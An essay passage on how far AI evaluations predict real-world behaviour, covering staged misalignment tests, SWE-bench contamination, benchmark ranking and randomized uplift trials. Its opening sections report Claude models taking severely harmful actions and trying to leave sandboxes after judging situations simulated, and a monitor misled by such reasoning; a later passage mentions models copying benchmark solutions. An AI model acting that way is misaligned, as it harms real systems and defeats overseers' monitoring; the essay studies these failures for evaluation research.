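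The exercises were partly to blame, because a test that gives a model no way to stop partly measures what the model does when it cannot stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an option to end the task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but the testing software failed to let it.

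Anthropic found no definite cause of the biased reading but suggests a likely contributor. Many of its models' training environments are simulations, so an uncertain model may lean towards concluding that it is in one. That conclusion was nearly always correct in training, much as an unfamiliar address on the simulated air base nearly always meant an attacker.

The staged tests before release had given little warning of the incidents. In the June system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly as aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than all earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview. No exercise in those tests had mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality while leaving the model no permitted solution. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. METR has an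 agreement to investigate the incidents independently, which matters because the September assessment is Anthropic's judgement of its own models.

### Staging the incidents again

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested its models on them. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise was outside the permitted targets. In another, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment it worked in.

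| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 did worst and that the newer models have improved, but warns against using these tests to rank the models exactly. The warning is sensible, since Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did.

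The first column has a more fundamental problem. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly stated in its reasoning that something about the situation was fake. For instance, the messages the auditor presented as coming from humans read as if a language model had written them. The 33% for Mythos 5.1 may therefore mean that the model would also harm real systems, or only that it correctly recognised a simulation. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the real incidents happened when something real was mistaken for a simulation, which cannot happen when everything is simulated.

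### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to build tests from records of real use. Li and colleagues describe a version that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, in which testers remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one, so that everything the model reads before replying comes from a real exchange. Mahoney and Chan used the same idea when they mixed real traffic into the 1999 data.

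The remedy also shares the limits of their experiment. Just as their server had no telnet sessions, ordinary conversations seldom give a model an opportunity for serious misconduct. Companies keep their records in-house for privacy, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Li and colleagues used conversations that people had made public, which they concede are unlikely to match any provider's real traffic.

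Replacing replies also leaves some traces of the original. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and the identity of the model that wrote the earlier messages still explained between 8% and 11% of the variance in how test-like the result looked. Agents raise a further problem because sending their actions to real systems could do damage. A simulation has to respond to those actions instead, which makes the scenario partly synthetic again from that point on.

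Anthropic's replays of its own incidents are tests of this kind, and their results depend heavily on which record the testers choose. Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time when placed at the decisive moment of the Mythos 5 incident, but almost never when placed at the decisive moment of the research model's incident. Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time in the first case and about 75% in the second. In all these replays, the model inherited another model's actions and chose only the next step, which differs from getting into the situation by itself.

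### Comparing tests with deployment

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is the most direct check on external validity, and OpenAI has started to track the gap. The comparison can show that a test misleads, and in which direction, even if nobody knows why. But it needs decisions in real use that resemble those in the test, and someone to judge whether each was right. It also works best for common behaviour, and it can only be made once a model is in use, which is too late for the worst kinds of misconduct.

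Rare events are hard to count even after they happen. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth case. The second covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing worse than the seven runs already known. A staged test of a few hundred runs could not estimate a rate that low, and comparing rates would give testers little information about it.

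### Examining internal activity

The closest equivalent to removing an artifact from the data is to suppress the model's internal signal of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which adjusting such signals shifted safety-relevant behaviour, and the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an Anthropic experiment of this type. The method has side effects, and one of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty answers when they adjusted the signal too strongly. Outside evaluators usually cannot use this method on commercial models because they see only the models' text.

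Anthropic also used tools that translate Mythos 5's internal activity into words to check whether the model meant what it wrote. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic calls this weakly suggestive, since the tools can produce false output.

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it can mislead. When Anthropic ran a monitoring program over the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor as well. With the reasoning removed, the program flagged about half. Removing the reasoning everywhere would not be a solution, because the research model's reasoning revealed the harm.

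*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes acting earlier, by filtering descriptions of specific tests and monitoring methods out of training text. Cam admits that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and has experiments under way. Opus 4.6 recognised a benchmark it had read about, and filtering could prevent that. It would help less when the test scenario itself is unconvincing, such as an invented company whose staff all write like the same language model.

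## SWE-bench Verified and how a benchmark is retired

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen the test's problems and answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is a programming test whose scores AI companies routinely quoted when they released new models. Nobody with comparable influence ever withdrew KDD Cup 99, so SWE-bench Verified shows what happens when an influential company tries to retire a benchmark.

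### How the benchmark works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track its faults. Each problem starts from an "issue", a report of a fault or missing feature, which a developer later resolved with a change to the code, called a patch. An agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and writes its own patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second group passed both before and after, and is used to check that the agent's patch has not broken anything else. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

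SWE-bench Verified uses real faults from software that people used, so synthetic data is not a problem, but its sample is narrow. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the benchmark as focused on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

SWE-bench Verified dates from August 2024. Developers had written the original tests to check their own fixes, so some tests checked for things that were not in the issue. One test required a warning in the exact words developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems. Three developers reviewed each problem, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. They excluded 68.3% and chose 500 of the rest. The screeners estimated that an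 experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the screening had probably removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

### The audit of 2026

Progress had slowed by early 2026. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The slowdown could have meant that models were reaching their limits or that the remaining problems were faulty.

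OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches that differed from the human fix in some detail. One problem's tests, for example, import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't include. One human fix had resolved three issues, but the agent received only the last of them and had to pass the tests for all three.

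The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The other 362 may well include problems with the opposite fault, tests that are too weak. A model would pass such tests every time, so OpenAI's selection method would leave those problems out.

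The 2024 screening missed these 82 problems, although a single objection was enough to exclude a problem. The screeners were not necessarily familiar with the projects, and they had no record of a strong model repeatedly failing the same test. Such a record gives reviewers a much better idea of where to look.

If all 82 problems were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6% without knowing the answers. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. If that covers all 500 problems, the model failed about 22 and therefore passed at least about 60 of the 82. Some of these may be solvable by a good guess, such as inferring a function's name from the project's naming conventions, and the model may also have seen the answers.

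### Evidence of contamination

The code, release notes and fixes of the 12 projects are public, and many AI companies train their models on public code. When OpenAI launched the benchmark, it warned that large models were likely to be contaminated. It first saw signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. This was correct, but the information dates from after the point in time when the problem is set.

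OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, giving each model 15 turns per problem. Another model judged how much each answer revealed. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone, including the numbers of the lines to change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

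This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, since line numbers are hard to guess. It does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not report how many problems were contaminated for each model, and a model that recalls a fix under persistent questioning may not use it when working on the problem. GPT-5 also had the answers while it questioned the models and could have leaked them, although OpenAI checked the strongest cases for leaks.

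Other researchers had found signs of contamination earlier. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time on this benchmark but at most 53% on tasks from elsewhere. *BenchChecker* (2026) adds that the models did this without being told how the project was organised. The difference matters more than the 76% alone, because a model that knows Django well can often guess the right file.

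*Cross-Context Verification* also cites a 2024 finding that 32.67% of successful patches involved a solution already given in the issue's text or comments. A model can use such a solution without having seen it in training.

Some contamination is easy to prevent. Epoch AI runs the benchmark without Internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so a model cannot look up the fix. Neither step affects what a model memorized during training.

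### What maintainers would accept

Even a patch that a model wrote without help may not be good enough to use. The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge proposed changes, called "pull requests" or PRs, into the main version. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

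Reviewers disagree about code, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. METR's figures imply that the tests passed about 58% of attempts, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

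The 68% is based on only 47 patches, and METR did not include that uncertainty in its margins of error. A rough 95% interval for the 68% runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

METR also estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

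| Model | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are unstable because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR considers the large difference between the columns robust. METR found only weak evidence that progress is slower when maintainers are the judges.

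The comparison was not entirely fair to the models because they had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. However, METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore the lack of new tests in the patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

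### Why passing tests is a different construct

Suppose a program that reads dates crashes on an empty line. The test that comes with the human fix checks that the program no longer crashes on one. One patch changes how the program handles any unreadable input. Another adds a special rule for empty lines, copied into four places. Both pass the test, but a maintainer would probably refuse the second, because the program would still crash on other unreadable input and somebody would have to keep all four copies consistent.

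Passing the tests shows only how a program behaves in the cases someone wrote down. A patch's fitness to merge also depends on whether other people can read the code and build on it. Some of the maintainers' objections were about this, such as poor style or disregard for the project's standards, and better tests would not remove them. Other objections were that the patch had not resolved the issue or had broken other code. The tests had missed these problems, and better tests could help.

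OpenAI found that the tests reject some correct patches, and METR found that they accept some unacceptable ones. These errors do not cancel out. METR also looked for correct patches that failed and found them in only one of 27 issues, compared with OpenAI's 59.4%. Most of the difference comes from the samples. METR checked a few failures by models of various strengths, and most of those patches were probably wrong, while OpenAI concentrated on problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve.

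### Staying with a benchmark and leaving it

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after helping to create it. Eight years after KDD Cup 99 was released, Brugger, who had no control over the dataset, wrote a letter asking researchers to abandon it. OpenAI could act faster because it had helped make the benchmark, could pay for six engineers per problem, and used the scores itself. Saturation also made the problem harder to ignore, though researchers kept using KDD Cup 99 even when scores on it were near the maximum.

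OpenAI's decision did not bind anyone else. SWE-bench's own page still offers the benchmark "for reliable evaluation of coding agents and language models". Epoch AI also still publishes results but has added the label "Flawed", the kind of warning Brugger wanted for KDD Cup 99.

Anthropic kept reporting the score, though with some care. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on another coding benchmark, notes that for Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic searched for problems that showed signs of memorisation and left them out of its headline figures. The June system card refers readers to similar screening for an earlier model. It also calls GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, saturated, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting it. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and higher on SWE-bench Verified.

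The obvious reason to keep using the benchmark is to compare models on the same test. Anthropic can show a rise from 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 95.5% for Mythos 5. The comparison with competitors is already weaker, because the same table has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Companies have also left out problems that would not run properly on their machines, so their scores cover different numbers of problems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This resembles testing on different samples of the KDD data, but it does less damage. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its own 16 excluded problems would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

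The best excuse for using KDD Cup 99 in 2007 was a lack of alternatives. That excuse hardly applies to SWE-bench Verified, because companies have plenty of other coding tests to choose from. However, the one OpenAI first recommended was not much better.

### The trouble with the replacement

OpenAI advised companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder problems. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The next day, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the feature. In one problem, the original developers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". They later corrected this, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a correct solution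 fails.

OpenAI eventually came to a similar conclusion. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and this time named no successor.

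OpenAI had something to gain from criticizing SWE-bench Pro. In Anthropic's June table, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the test, well behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. But outsiders had reported the faults months earlier, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its index of coding agents in mid-June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm removed it because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history, a shortcut much like those CAISI found in its logs.

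A more promising design is FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, which Anthropic describes in its June system card. Maintainers of the projects wrote the 150 tasks. A patch has to pass hidden tests, and its score also depends on other criteria, such as whether it includes adequate tests. A language model judges some of these criteria. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, compared with 95% on SWE-bench Verified. This design is closer to what METR's maintainers were judging. But the tasks come from public projects, so they may also become contaminated.

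Replacing a benchmark every year or so interrupts the record of progress and introduces new faults that can go unnoticed for a while. This is one reason to keep an old benchmark whose faults people know.

### Why rankings can survive

The strongest case for long-lived benchmarks comes from image recognition. Researchers competed for about a decade on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, and adjusted their models in light of the same test images. Statisticians would expect this to spoil the test through overfitting, in which a model comes to fit the quirks of those particular images.

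Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same sources, and for ImageNet also from a similar period, and had people check the labels according to the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

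new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both in per cent. A model that scored 80% on the old images would get about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would get about 57.5%. Both lose more than 11 points, yet the gap between them grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.1.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. Overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern, because the designers of those models had had the longest time to adapt to the old images. Chance could account for only about one point of the fall on 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

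Researchers have proposed several reasons why so much reuse did so little harm. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, showed that ImageNet models agree with each other much more often than their accuracy alone would predict. When two models get nearly the same images right, only the few on which they disagree can separate their scores, which leaves less room for luck. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the best score so far and ignore small changes, so they learn little about the particular test images. The pattern extends beyond photographs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites an analysis of Kaggle contests in which the order of entries on the public leaderboard closely predicted their order on data the entrants never saw.

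Moritz Hardt, who worked with Mania on the similarity paper, makes the broadest version of this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt calls rankings, not scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Researchers tested how far rankings carry over by building ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

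### What a ranking cannot tell

This argument supports comparisons between models but not absolute scores, which fell by more than ten points in Recht's experiment when models were tested on new photographs from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise finds that the evidence from ImageNet supports conclusions about which model is better, but not about the error rate to expect on other images.

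A researcher choosing between two methods needs to know only which one performs better, but a network operator needs to know how many false alarms a detector will raise, because even the best of ten detectors may raise too many. Companies that use benchmarks to judge danger also need more than a ranking. OpenAI, for example, developed SWE-bench Verified partly to help decide whether a model's ability to act autonomously had reached a certain level of risk.

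Even the ranking is less reliable for language models. Hardt points out that nobody outside a company knows what its model trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same extra training on the benchmark's subject before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. This compares the models' potential, which is useful to researchers but less useful to people who will use the models as sold.

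Many language model benchmarks also combine several tasks, which users may weight differently. Different models can then be best for different users, so developers can learn more from the results. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four such benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard showed results by task for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development, as opposed to a deliberate attack, causes the same problem.

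The evidence from coding benchmarks is mixed. In METR's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first whether tests or maintainers grade the code, but GPT-5 falls from second place under the tests to a tie for last under the maintainers. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models, a difference the tests could not detect. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the company's index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

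### Could the argument rescue KDD Cup 99?

Mahoney and Chan's experiment offers some support for the idea. When they mixed in real traffic, the five complete detectors found far fewer attacks, but their ranking did not change. Four of the five came from the same two researchers and shared a scoring formula, so this may be another case of similar models' scores rising and falling together.

The ranking changes if the one-byte detector is included, because it would have come third of six on the simulated traffic and last on the mixed traffic. A ranking can survive a change of data when all the systems rely on roughly the same mixture of real signals and artifacts, but not when one of them relies on an artifact alone, and nobody can tell from the scores which case applies.

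KDD Cup 99 scores also leave little room to rank programs, because even untuned classifiers did so well. And break-ins are so rare in the data that a perfectly stable ranking would be almost no evidence of which program was best at catching them.

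## Randomized trials that checked what benchmark scores predicted

In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers judged patches that models had already written, so the study didn't test whether models help people do their work. A randomised trial can test this directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI tool and comparing the results. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation across the groups, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the tool.

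A similar trial could have measured how well an intrusion detector worked in practice, which accuracy on KDD Cup 99 did not show. Researchers could have installed a new detector at a randomly chosen half of a few hundred organisations, then compared how many break-ins each half caught and how many hours analysts spent on false alarms. Alarms that operators could not interpret would have counted against the detector even if nobody had anticipated the problem. But break-ins are rare, so the trial would have had to be long and large. Intrusion detection researchers rarely had such evidence, and people in the field recognised the gap between benchmark scores and performance in deployment mainly through their own judgement. Language models are easier to study because each participant can attempt a set task and produce a result within hours or weeks.

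### Medical advice from chatbots

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, published a medical trial with colleagues in 2025. The 1,298 participants, members of the British public, were given descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. They had to say what condition might be the cause and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

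When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right next step in about 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right step in about 44%, no better than the control group on either measure. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which cites the trial, attributes the drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from people without medical training.

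Scores on exam-style medical questions did not predict these failures, and neither did a test that included conversations with patients played by language models.

Simulated patients have much the same weakness as the simulated staff of the 1998 air base, because simulated users hold tidier conversations than real people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. The models behaved more alike than the people did. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably.

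Testing with simulated users can make an agent's score too low as well as too high. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents completed 30.8% of the hardest tasks with American participants but about 0% with simulated users. On a group of moderate tasks, they completed 39.0% with people and about 60% with simulated users. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct such scores.

Breda and colleagues tested the explanation about missing information on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to get more information. Clinicians then checked 517 cases in which the user had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. They counted the chatbot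 as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. On average, the four versions that asked follow-up questions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one.

This supports the idea that much of the problem lies in the conversation, which can be improved. It does not show that the chatbot leaves people better off, because every participant had a chatbot. The score measures the chatbot's list of suggestions, while Bean's trial measured what the person concluded. Most of Breda's team works at Google, which makes the model.

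A later Google trial also lacked a group without AI. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 American adults prepare for a doctor's appointment with a purpose-built chatbot or a plain one based on the same model. They conclude that a structured conversation helped more. They found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings and participants' own, so a trial that collects only one set of ratings may miss something.

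The choice of users can also reverse a result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those using a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none in the control group. Medical students know which details matter and can probably tell a sensible suggestion from a poor one. The cases also differed from Bean's, so the students' training may not explain the whole contrast.

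### What benchmarks suggested about novices in biology

The biology trials test whether a language model could help an untrained person do laboratory work that might be misused, such as rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. By early 2025, benchmark scores looked alarming, with OpenAI's o3 outscoring 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities.

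*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people did biology tasks on a computer with and without models. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the Internet. Another 47 with programming experience each usually did one long computing task. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and those with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. As in the medical trial, the models working alone often did better than the people using them, but here the people with models still did far better than those without.

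### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with the Internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the Internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

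Participants received goals but no training or instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Success with models | Success with Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
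|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |

The difference in the first row is between four people and five. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells was close (P = 0.059).

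The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. This was one of many comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for their number. The group with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A statistical model fitted after the trial, which pooled all five tasks, estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

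### What a null result of this size can exclude

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the Internet group reached 6.6%. At that baseline, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds, to about 12%, only 36% of the time, and a tripling, to about 17%, 73% of the time.

The trial rules out the gain that experts and skilled forecasters predicted if the gain is measured as a difference between the groups, but not if it is measured as a ratio. They had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them, which is a gain of 15 percentage points, or a success rate 2.25 times as high. The interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better, but the interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62.

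The ratio may matter more for safety. If 1,000 such novices tried the core tasks with the Internet alone, about 66 would succeed. The trial does not rule out that models would add nearly 70 more, doubling the number of people with the skill.

Zhang and colleagues measured a 4.16-fold gain on computer-based tasks, using much the same generation of models as Hong and colleagues. That gain is well above the upper limit of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task. The two ratios measure different things (correct answers and completed procedures), but anyone who used the first to predict the second would have overestimated it.

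The trial provides little evidence about other people or conditions. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to join the steps into one continuous project. These conditions made success easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But participants could not study at home, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. A more determined or practised user might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

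Even so, respondents' estimates of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range after they saw the result and each other's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

### Hands or advice

The null result had two obvious explanations. Laboratory work may depend on skills that people learn only by doing, in which case better models would help little. Alternatively, the mid-2025 models may have given bad advice, a problem that later models could fix.

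Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces from a set of 17, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the bottleneck was manual skill. But according to the notebooks, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

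The models are therefore part of the problem, though 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. The Internet group did no worse on this task without any model, so bad advice cannot be the only obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect. As of November 2026 that is still a prediction, because they measured improvement in the advice, not in what novices do with it.

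### Experienced programmers, with and without AI

The trials of software developers show how quickly a sound result can go out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed the tasks first, and then chance decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

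S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

after an adjustment for how difficult the tasks were. S came out at +19%, so a job that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes with AI. The 95% interval ran from +2% to +39%.

AI slowed the developers down, contrary to the forecasts. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, so a survey of users would have wrongly suggested that it sped up their work.

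Earlier experiments had found large gains on artificial tasks. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. That task required no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembled code that the model saw in training. In the METR trial, the code was a decade old on average and ran to over a million lines, and the developers had far more context on it than the tools did. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general, and thought better tools might well reverse the result in the same setting.

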